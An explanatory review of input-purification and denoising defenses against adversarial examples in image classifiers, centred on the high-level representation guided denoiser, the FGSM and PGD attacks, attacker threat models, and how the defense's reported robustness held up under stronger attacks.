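# Denoising and input-purification defenses against adversarial examples, and how they fared under adaptive attack

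## What are adversarial examples, and why try to clean the input?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that labels a picture as, for example, "ostrich" or "washing machine". An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong. Input purification is a family of defenses that process the input before classification and are meant to remove the attacker's changes. Denoising is the kind of purification that treats those changes as noise. The best-known early case, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) from Tsinghua University, won the defense track of a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, but within months attackers who took it into account had cut its accuracy to zero. Researchers have since proposed more purifiers, most recently ones built on diffusion models,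 and others have continued to attack them.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a different, chosen label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise was much less effective. Networks correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but none of the adversarial digits, which had roughly a sixteenth of that distortion. Many examples computed for one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images, a property called transfer.

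### The perturbation budget

Most later researchers fix a limit on the change in advance and measure how much damage an attacker can do within it. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the most an attacker may change any pixel value. The altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L-infinity norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the difference. Digital images normally store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of ε = 4, also written 4/255, therefore lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, a shift of up to about 1.6% of the full range. The attacker can make changes of this size to every pixel at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε = 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they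 notice them at all.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes are enough, starting with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n even when the change to each pixel stays the same size. Inception v3, a standard classifier in this literature, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colors, so n is about 268,000. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, and these changes cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

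The budget, ε, is a narrow convention that does not cover rotations or conspicuous changes to an image, either of which a real attacker might use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) call this model of the attacker "highly limited" but recommend working with it anyway. It is precise enough to test against, and a system that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

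### Computing an adversarial example

For an image x with correct label y, a network's loss L(f(x), y) grows as the network f gives less probability to y. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each color value of each pixel. A positive entry means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would raise the loss. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

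The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every input value moves by the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss. This is the worst possible change for a linear classifier with two classes, but it only approximates the worst change for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only near x. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets, and that raising ε as far as 32 lowered it little further.

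Their own method, iterated FGSM, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size. If a value has moved more than ε from the original image, Clip returns it to the edge of the budget. Clip also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, with five steps at ε = 4 and twenty at ε = 16. Because the attack follows the loss as it curves, it finds finer perturbations than FGSM and causes more errors for budgets below about 48.

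Projected gradient descent (PGD) is now the standard iterative attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a version that applies the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. An attacker can restart it many times and keep the most damaging result. ("Projection" is the general name for what Clip does.) To learn how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses for a given image were close together, with no outliers. From these experiments they conjectured, without proving it, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

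All of these attacks also have a targeted version, in which the attacker lowers the loss for a particular wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### What the attacker knows

The formulas above assume that the attacker can compute gradients of the system under attack, which depends on what the attacker knows about it. The same defense can look excellent or worthless depending on how much knowledge its testers assume the attacker has.

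The weakest attacker is an oblivious one, who doesn't know that any defense exists and computes adversarial examples against the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this the zero-knowledge case. Even so, the attacker may know every weight of the classifier.

In a transfer attack without queries, the attacker can neither inspect the target model nor try images on it, so they compute adversarial examples on their own model and rely on them to transfer. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), anywhere from a few percent to almost all of the examples may transfer, depending on the two models and the data. Attacking several models at once makes transfer more likely. Iterated attacks cause more errors than single-step attacks on the model used to compute them, but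 often transfer at lower rates, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) notes. The attacker may still know or guess what kind of defense the target uses and build a copy of it.

An attacker with query access can submit images and see the outputs, either labels alone or probabilities. The attacker can use these outputs to train a substitute model that imitates the target, or estimate the gradient directly by making small changes to an image and comparing the outputs. Both methods take longer than backpropagation but require no knowledge of the system's internals.

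A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, including the purifier and its weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should test defenses against this attacker by default. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against weaker ones, but not the reverse. A defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

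An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. The attacker can have any level of access, as long as they know or suspect what the defense is. Someone who has all the weights and runs PGD with its default settings has white-box access, but the attack is not adaptive. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defenses against adaptive attackers who lack white-box access and have 1% to 100% of the training data. Adapting an attack takes judgment, and might mean choosing a different loss function or finding a way around a component that makes gradients useless (a problem known as gradient masking). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks, and no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

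### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity that a defender would like to know is the adversarial risk, the expected worst loss inside the budget:

R(f) = E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]

The maximum is over every image x′ within ε of x, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, then 1 − R(f) is the share of images that no attack within ε can make f misclassify. Nobody can compute this maximum by brute force, because at ε = 4 each color value has up to nine possible settings, so a photograph with 268,000 values has up to about 9^268,000 candidate images around it.

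Researchers instead report robust accuracy, the share of images that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better attack might have succeeded. If PGD fools a classifier on 60 of 100 images, accuracy on those 100 images under the best possible attack is at most 40%, and if another attack then fools 10 of the remaining 40, it is at most 30%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary test accuracy, which may come out too high or too low by chance, an error that shrinks with a larger test set. The error in a robustness test always favors the defense, and removing it takes stronger attacks rather than more images. The paper calls the gap between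 the true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

### Changing the classifier or cleaning its input

Adversarial training changes the classifier by generating adversarial examples against it as it learns and training it to label them correctly. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later generalized the method as choosing the weights that minimize the adversarial risk, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. This figure is modest but has some support. Uesato and colleagues trained a network in the same way and tested it at ε = 8. It kept 47% accuracy under gradient-based attack and 51%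 under an attack that needed no gradients. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under the gradient-free attack but not under PGD.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. Before 2018, researchers working on ImageNet mostly used single-step attacks to reduce that computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Tramèr and colleagues, showed that a network can reach a low training loss under these attacks by making its loss surface sharply curved around each image. A single gradient step can then fail to find adversarial examples that remain close by. On an Inception v3 network trained this way, a single-step attack computed from the network's own weights caused errors on 26.6% of images, while the same attack computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. The second attack used less information about the defended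 network, so it should not have done better if the first figure reflected real robustness. The paper's solution, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models. The network being trained cannot affect how strong those examples are, and the resulting models resist transfer attacks considerably better.

In input purification, the defender puts a function D, which takes an image x and returns an image, in front of a fixed classifier f, so the system computes f(D(x)). Adversarial perturbations often look like fine-grained noise, and engineers already had many tools for removing noise. Some proposals for D used ready-made operations such as median filters and JPEG compression, and others used neural networks trained for the purpose.

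Cleaning the input was attractive largely for practical reasons, since an organization with a good classifier could leave it unchanged, and D could take little computation to train. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, built their training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs and trained for fewer than 30 passes over the data, whereas ensemble adversarial training had used all 1.2 million photographs and about 200 passes. They also found that a denoiser trained with one classifier could protect another. However, D also processes unaltered images and may blur or distort them, so the classifier loses some accuracy on those images.

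Another difficulty is that f(D(x)) is itself a classifier, with its own adversarial risk. If D is differentiable, an attacker can use the chain rule to compute gradients through f and D back to the original pixels, then run PGD on the combination exactly as on f alone. So even if D repairs the adversarial examples of f, the combination may still have many of its own.

Gu and Rigazio's *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) was, according to Liao and colleagues, the first paper to propose denoising autoencoders as a defense. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gu and Rigazio made adversarial examples for four small classifiers and trained autoencoders to turn them back into the originals while leaving clean digits unchanged.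 The defense worked very well against attacks that didn't take it into account. Error on the adversarial digits fell from nearly 100% to between 2% and 3% when the autoencoder had trained on examples from the same classifier, and stayed below 10% when it had trained on examples from another. Even an autoencoder trained with random noise instead of adversarial examples reduced the error to between about 5% and 12%.

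Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as a single network. They measured the average distortion needed to get almost every digit misclassified. This distortion measures the change over the whole image, so it is not comparable with ε.

| Classifier | Error on its adversarial digits, undefended | Error on the same digits after the autoencoder | Distortion needed to fool the classifier alone | Distortion needed to fool the pair |
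|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

In all four cases, an attacker needed only 40% to 59% as much distortion to fool the defended system as to fool the bare classifier. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder introduced additional blind spots because it was trained without knowledge of the classification task. They added that an attacker can always backpropagate through a pre-processing step to find new adversarial examples, and they turned to training the classifier itself to respond less sharply to small changes. That raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27%, but the attacks still succeeded.

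## How does the high-level representation guided denoiser work?

Liao and colleagues released HGD in December 2017 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. They began with the same kind of denoiser as Gu and Rigazio, but applied it to full-size photographs. It did poorly against attacks aimed at the classifier it was meant to protect, and their attempt to explain why led to HGD.

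### The first attempt: matching pixels

In adversarial training, a single network has to learn to classify images and to resist perturbations. Liao and colleagues thought that this made both tasks harder than necessary, and that a separate network could learn to remove perturbations while the classifier stayed as it was. Their denoiser D takes an adversarial image x′ and returns a cleaned image x̂ = D(x′). Training adjusts the weights of D to reduce the loss

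L = ‖x − x̂‖

where x is the original photograph and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences between corresponding values (the L1 norm). They called this network a pixel-guided denoiser, because the loss compares the two images pixel by pixel.

The researchers tried two designs for the denoiser. One was a convolutional autoencoder, whose middle layer may be too narrow for the fine detail of a photograph. The other was a U-net, an architecture that other researchers had developed for marking out structures in medical images. Its first half has five blocks of convolutional layers, and each block after the first halves the width and height of its input. The second half has four blocks, which enlarge the result step by step to full size. Through lateral connections, each block in the second half also receives the output of the first-half block with the same resolution, so edges and textures can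 reach the output without passing through the middle. Removing these connections turns the U-net into the autoencoder.

The U-net does not have to redraw the photograph. It outputs an estimate of the perturbation, dx̂, and a shortcut from input to output subtracts this estimate:

x̂ = x′ − dx̂

If the network outputs zero everywhere, the image passes through unchanged, so training only has to teach it small corrections.

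Liao and colleagues put each denoiser in front of Inception v3 and tested the pair on oblivious attacks.

| Denoiser | Pixel error, unaltered images | Pixel error, attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attack at ε = 4 | Accuracy, attack at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0150 | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

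At ε = 16, the U-net reduced the pixel error by more than 60% and the autoencoder by less than 20%. Yet the classifier labeled 36.7% of the autoencoder's images correctly and only 13.8% of the U-net's, slightly fewer than with no denoiser. The gap was widest for a four-step iterated attack, where the paper's supplement gives 35.8% for the autoencoder and 5.9% for the U-net.

The autoencoder's pixel error was the same on unaltered photographs as on adversarial ones, so most of it was probably detail lost in the middle layer. Losing that detail lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 18 percentage points, but much of the perturbation seems to have been lost with it. The U-net kept the detail, along with enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. It did worse than the autoencoder only on attacks aimed at the classifier itself. On attacks transferred from a different network, Inception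 v4, it was more accurate, with 55.7% against 48.8% at ε = 16.

### Error amplification

To find out what happened to the leftover perturbation, Liao and colleagues followed it through the classifier. If f_l(x) stands for the values that layer l computes from an image x, and x_p is a perturbed version of that image, the perturbation level at layer l is

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

A level of 0.1 means the total change in the layer's values is a tenth of their total size. Dividing by that size makes layers comparable even when their values differ in scale.

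Liao and colleagues calculated E_l for adversarial images, for the same images after the pixel-guided denoiser, and for photographs with random noise. At the pixel level, the denoised images were much closer to the originals than the adversarial images were, but their difference from the originals grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network, it was almost as large as for the undenoised adversarial images and much larger than for the photographs with random noise. The researchers called this growth the error amplification effect.

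Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain adversarial examples, and it also suggests why a small remainder of a perturbation can do so much harm. If a denoiser shrinks every entry of the perturbation to 40% of its size but leaves the signs unchanged, the classifier's output still shifts by 40% of the original amount, because the entries' effects all add up in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

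The measurement covered only 30 images and one attack, which Liao and colleagues picked because it showed the mismatch between pixel error and accuracy especially clearly. Later experiments support the general idea, but the growth they found was less regular. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, trained a U-net and a related network, FusionNet, to match pixels on small photographs. In one test with a transferred iterated attack, FusionNet cut the mean squared pixel error from 3.6 to 1.4, but accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 45.7%, compared with 82.0% on unaltered images. They also measured the perturbation inside five classifiers. Its average size stayed small through the convolutional layers and then jumped at the last, fully connected layer. The angle between the original and perturbed outputs instead grew in the convolutional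 layers and, in four of the five classifiers, shrank again at the end. Unlike E_l, their measure of size doesn't adjust for how large a layer's values normally are, which may account for part of the late jump.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, calculated how much the perturbation grows between each layer and the next, for 12 combinations of dataset and network. They used harmlessly altered images to set a limit for each step. On average, about 88% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one step or more, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered ones, and the largest step accounted for 70% of the total amplification. So a small remaining perturbation tends to grow, but often in one or two places rather than steadily through the network.

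### The new loss: matching what the classifier computes

A low pixel error was evidently no guarantee of a correct label. Liao and colleagues kept the U-net and replaced the loss with

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where l is a layer near the top of the classifier. This is the "high-level representation" in the name.

In each training step, the clean photograph x goes directly through the classifier, and the output at layer l, f_l(x), becomes the target. The denoiser turns the adversarial version x′ into x̂, which goes through the same classifier to give f_l(x̂). The difference between the two outputs is backpropagated through the classifier to update the denoiser's weights, while the classifier's weights stay frozen. The classifier is used to measure how much the remaining perturbation affects layer l.

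HGD has three variants. The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer, which the classifier averages and passes to its final linear layer. These outputs contain more information than the class scores computed from them. The logits-guided denoiser compares those scores, called logits, which the classifier converts into probabilities and which directly determine the predicted label. Neither variant needs labels for its training images, because the clean image supplies the target. Both still depend on labels indirectly, because the frozen classifier learned its features from labeled images.

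The class-label-guided denoiser needs labels because its training minimizes the classifier's ordinary loss, L(f(D(x′)), y), where y is the correct label, with no comparison to the clean image. Training it this way is close to adversarially training the combined network f(D(x)) with the classifier frozen, except that the adversarial examples stay fixed as the denoiser learns.

In tests, all three variants were far more accurate than the pixel-guided denoiser and differed little from one another. Liao and colleagues made the logits-guided version their default and entered the feature-guided one in the NIPS competition. When they repeated the layer-by-layer measurement with the logits-guided denoiser, the perturbation at the top of the classifier was close to the level that random noise produces.

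Another response to error amplification is to remove the perturbation inside the classifier. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) showed feature maps from a network that had mistaken a digital clock for a space heater. Strong responses were concentrated on meaningful parts of the clean photograph, but in the adversarial version they also appeared across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues added filters to the classifier to suppress these responses and adversarially trained the whole network. Under a targeted white-box PGD attack with ten steps at ε = 16, adversarial training alone gave 52.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the filters raised it to 55.7%. Most of the robustness therefore came from retraining the classifier, which HGD was designed to avoid.

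### A training set made from seven attacks

Liao and colleagues built the denoiser's training set from 30 photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They applied seven attacks to each of the 30,000 photographs, which produced 210,000 adversarial images. Four were single-step FGSM attacks, one each on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, ResNet-50 v2, and all three networks together. The other three were iterated FGSM attacks on all three networks together, with two, four and eight steps. The perturbation budget for each adversarial image was a random whole number from 1 to 16. They treated another 10,000 photographs the same way to make a validation set for choosing the best version of the denoiser.

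Liao and colleagues computed all of these attacks before training began, against classifiers without a denoiser. Unlike the examples in adversarial training, the images stayed the same as the denoiser changed. The adversarial risk of a defended system depends on the worst image within the budget, while HGD's training loss is an average over seven images per photograph. A low loss shows that the denoiser can handle those seven and others like them, but does not show whether it can handle the images an attacker would find by computing gradients through the denoiser and classifier together.

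Liao and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They wrote that HGD's ability to denoise depends on how representative its training attacks are, and suggested training on more kinds of attacks or having a second network generate attacks during training.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, tested how much the fixed examples matter. They trained an HGD on CIFAR-10 in front of an adversarially trained classifier and attacked the pair with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with full access to both parts and a budget of ε = 8. Accuracy under attack was 44.1% for the classifier alone and 17.4% with the HGD in front of it. They then retrained the denoiser with its original loss, but on adversarial examples computed against the denoiser and classifier together. White-box accuracy improved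 considerably but was still lower than that of the classifier alone.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the denoiser, which an attacker can cause to produce badly distorted images. In one of their tests, the attacked images had an average L1 distance from the originals of 7.5 before purification and 18.7 after it. They therefore designed another denoiser, trained on white-box attacks against the whole system with a loss that also penalizes wrong labels and distorted features. With this denoiser, the system kept 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was no more robust than the bare classifier.

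Several later purifiers also involve the classifier in training. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) freezes the classifier, as HGD does, and fine-tunes the purifier with a classification loss on newly generated adversarial examples. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a classification loss, to fine-tune a purifier based on a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image. Both resemble the class-label-guided variant of HGD. Xiaolin Hu, who co-wrote the HGD paper, also co-wrote *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which trains a diffusion-based purifier on adversarial noise generated using the classifier.

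### Why the cleaned image is noisier

HGD returns images that are further from the original photographs, measured by pixel values, than the adversarial images it receives, even though a denoiser should bring an image closer to the original.

To examine this, Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that each denoiser predicted, dx̂ = x′ − x̂, against the true perturbation, dx′ = x′ − x, and fitted a line

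dx̂ = k · dx′

A perfect denoiser would give k = 1 with no scatter. The pixel-guided denoiser had k below 1, so it typically removed only part of the perturbation. The logits-guided denoiser had k above 1, so it tended to subtract more than the attacker had added. If an attacker raises a pixel value from 120 to 124, a denoiser with k = 1.5 will on average lower it to 118.

The points for the logits-guided denoiser also scattered widely around the line. This scatter must account for much of the extra noise, because overshooting alone would leave an image noisier than the attack did only if k were above 2.

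Because the pixel-guided denoiser's slope was low, Liao and colleagues tested doubling its output in their supplement. Subtracting 2dx̂ instead of dx̂ brought the slope close to 1, with no other change to the network. Accuracy under the oblivious attacks rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4, and from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16. Under attacks transferred from Inception v4 at ε = 16, it rose from 55.7% to 67.4%. On unaltered images it fell from 75.3% to 73.7%. The logits-guided denoiser still did better, with 69.2% under the oblivious attacks at ε = 16 and 76.2% on unaltered images. Removing too little of the perturbation therefore explains much of the pixel-guided denoiser's poor accuracy, but not all of it.

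This result also weakens the case against pixel losses in general, since a single multiplication recovered about two thirds of the difference between the two denoisers at ε = 16. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports that two later purifiers trained with a pixel loss, DISCO and the paper's own MAEP, achieve good accuracy against attackers unaware of the purifier. DISCO's training loss is the L1 distance between the cleaned and original images, the same loss that Liao and colleagues abandoned. Matching pixels can evidently be enough to stop such attackers when the network and training data are different.

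Chen and Lu also computed PGD perturbations for CIFAR-10 images and subtracted them from the clean originals, which gives the same result as a denoiser that overshoots with k = 2 on the adversarial versions. An undefended classifier still labeled 89.9% of these images correctly, so overshooting is apparently much less harmful than removing too little of the perturbation.

Liao and colleagues suggested that the logits-guided denoiser may clean images "in a relatively aggressive way". Its loss has no pixel term, so any image x̂ that produces nearly the same values at layer l as the original has a low loss, however different it looks. The denoiser can therefore leave some of the attacker's perturbation in place and add its own perturbation to offset the effect on the classifier.

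*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries (2021)* later turned the same idea into a defense that requires no training. For each input, an extra layer in front of the classifier searches for a small perturbation that makes the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. As Chen and Lu point out, this can reinforce the wrong label if the attack has already changed the prediction. HGD learns its corrections from pairs of clean and adversarial images, so it can correct a wrong label if the attack resembles those in its training set.

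## What did the authors' own tests show?

Liao and colleagues tested HGD on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each class, none of which they had used to train the denoiser. They made eight adversarial versions of each photograph, using four attacks, each at two perturbation budgets, ε = 4 and ε = 16.

The researchers called half of the resulting 80,000 images the "white-box" test set. They made these images with two attacks that they had also used to make training images. One was a single FGSM step on Inception v3, the classifier that HGD was protecting. The other was a four-step attack on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-50 v2 together. For the "black-box" set, they ran single-step and four-step attacks on Inception v4, which they had kept out of training.

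The TSAIL team computed each adversarial image once and tested every defense on the same files. Their released code, *Guided-Denoise*, includes a script that runs the attacks on a folder of photographs and saves the adversarial versions. Reusing fixed images saves computation and gives every defense the same test, but a real attacker might change the images in response to the defense.

### Accuracy on the two test sets

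HGD in this table is the logits-guided version. The network with ensemble adversarial training is an Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues trained, also without using Inception v4.

| Defense | Unaltered images | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | "Black-box", ε = 4 | "Black-box", ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
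| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At ε = 4, HGD brought accuracy on both sets to within about 1.5 percentage points of the undefended classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs. It lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by half a point. It beat ensemble adversarial training by 3 to 5 points at ε = 4 and by 10 to 11 at ε = 16.

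The class-label-guided variant did even better on the "white-box" set, with 73.2% accuracy at ε = 16. At ε = 4 it correctly labeled 75.8% of the attacked images but only 74.9% of the unaltered ones. An attack should not make images easier to classify. A likely explanation is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention as a known weakness of FGSM. An attack computed from the correct label can leave a trace of that label in the perturbation, and a denoiser trained with labels could learn to use it. If so, some of this variant's accuracy would disappear if the attacker used a different method.

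### Other classifiers and unseen classes

HGD learns from the responses of one classifier, so Liao and colleagues tested whether it would also protect another. They put the denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and the ResNet's accuracy on the "white-box" images at ε = 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. On unaltered images, the Inception-trained denoiser lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the ResNet-trained one.

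But the ResNet was easier to defend than Inception v3. Without a denoiser, the ResNet still labeled 63.3% of the "white-box" images correctly at ε = 4, compared with 14.5% for Inception v3, presumably because most of the attack targeted other networks.

In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on photographs from 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the remaining 250. They used 40 photographs per class instead of 30, which kept the training set at 30,000. On the "black-box" images at ε = 16, accuracy was 72.2%, the same as in the main test. On the "white-box" images it was 65.7%, compared with 69.2% in the main test. According to the supplement, most of this drop came from FGSM, where accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.4%. Under the four-step attack it fell by about a point.

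The 250 classes were new to the denoiser but not to Inception v3, which had already learned all 1,000. The researchers also used photographs from the 250 to choose the best version of the denoiser. Still, the result is good evidence that HGD had learned to counteract a type of perturbation rather than just memorizing what particular photographs or classes look like. It could do this on new images after training on relatively few.

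The most accurate combination in the supplement averaged the logits of Inception v3 and the adversarially trained network, each with its own denoiser. It scored 73.4% on the "white-box" set and 75.7% on the "black-box" set at ε = 16. Averaging the same two classifiers without denoisers gave 30.0% and 56.6%.

### A lead that depended on the attack

Each figure in the main table is an average over a single-step and a four-step attack, which hides a large difference between them. Liao and colleagues list the attacks separately in the supplement. They also report a harder test, with images computed against five networks at once: VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception v2, Inception v4 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. These are the results at ε = 16:

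| Attack | Ensemble adversarial training | HGD | HGD's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, on Inception v3 | 58.3% | 74.2% | 15.9 |
| Single-step, on Inception v4 | 57.3% | 74.0% | 16.7 |
| Single-step, on five networks | 50.2% | 70.5% | 20.3 |
| Four-step, on three networks | 57.7% | 64.1% | 6.4 |
| Four-step, on Inception v4 | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 |
| Eight-step, on five networks | 59.3% | 59.4% | 0.1 |

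HGD was far ahead of adversarial training on every single-step attack, but its lead was much smaller on the iterated ones. Under the eight-step attack on five networks, the two differed by a tenth of a point, which is ten images in 10,000 and well within chance. At ε = 4, the same attack gave 69.2% for HGD and 67.6% for adversarial training. Liao and colleagues nevertheless wrote of the five-network test that HGD "still outperforms" adversarial training "by a large margin", which is true only of the single-step attacks.

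Part of the explanation is that single-step attacks were a hard test for adversarial training, the rival defense, because they often transfer better than iterated ones, as Tramèr and colleagues had noted. They were an easy test for HGD, since a denoiser may readily recognize changes that are almost all the same size, and four of HGD's seven training attacks were FGSM. At ε = 16, HGD coped better with FGSM than with the four-step attack on three networks, even though FGSM changed the average pixel more than twice as much.

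An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so each defense's lowest score matters more than its average. HGD's lowest score was still higher, at 59.4% against 50.2%.

But all of these attacks are FGSM or its iterated version. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defense only with attacks used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness, and that including nearly identical attacks adds little information. They also recommend checking that an attack succeeds more often when it is allowed larger perturbations. FGSM fails this check on Inception v3 even without a defense, since accuracy was 21.6% at ε = 4 and 23.9% at ε = 16. The tests therefore show that HGD handles new images and new source networks when the attack method is similar to those used in training, but they provide little evidence about other methods.

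### Who the "white-box" attacker was

Liao and colleagues called an attack white-box if the attacker computed it on the protected classifier, or on a group of networks that included it. This definition left out the denoiser, and they made their "white-box" images using gradients through Inception v3 alone. In a footnote, they acknowledged that these "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner had expected any defense to withstand such an attacker.

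Despite the footnote, Liao and colleagues still list greater robustness to white-box attacks in their abstract as an advantage over ensemble adversarial training. Others also used the term loosely. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) observe that many papers claim white-box security only against oblivious attackers, and they consider such security useless in practice.

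The results suggest that the tests were incomplete. Knowing a system's weights should help an attacker, and it did against the bare classifier, whose accuracy at ε = 4 was 14.5% on the "white-box" set and 61.2% on the "black-box" set. With HGD in place, accuracy was almost identical on the two sets, at 75.2% and 75.1%. Knowing Inception v3's weights no longer helped because the attacker now faced f(D(x)), the denoiser and classifier combined, instead of Inception v3 alone.

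Uesato and colleagues reproduced the 75% result at ε = 2. They classed the test as a transfer attack, since it used the undefended classifier in place of the defended system, and warned that such a test can miss the defended system's own adversarial examples.

The mislabeling matters most for the comparison with adversarial training. The weights of an adversarially trained network give an attacker the whole defended system, while the weights of HGD's classifier leave out the denoiser. In the main table, neither system faced an attacker with full knowledge, because the images that targeted Inception v3 were transfer attacks on the adversarially trained network, which has different weights.

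In the supplement, Liao and colleagues computed attacks using the adversarially trained network. That network scored 71.4% at ε = 4 and 61.7% at ε = 16 on its own, and 75.0% and 72.5% with an HGD trained for it in front. But the attacker had only the adversarially trained network's weights, so the attack took account of the whole system in the first case and only part of it in the second. In Zhou and colleagues' later experiment on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had both parts, adding the denoiser made the system much less robust.
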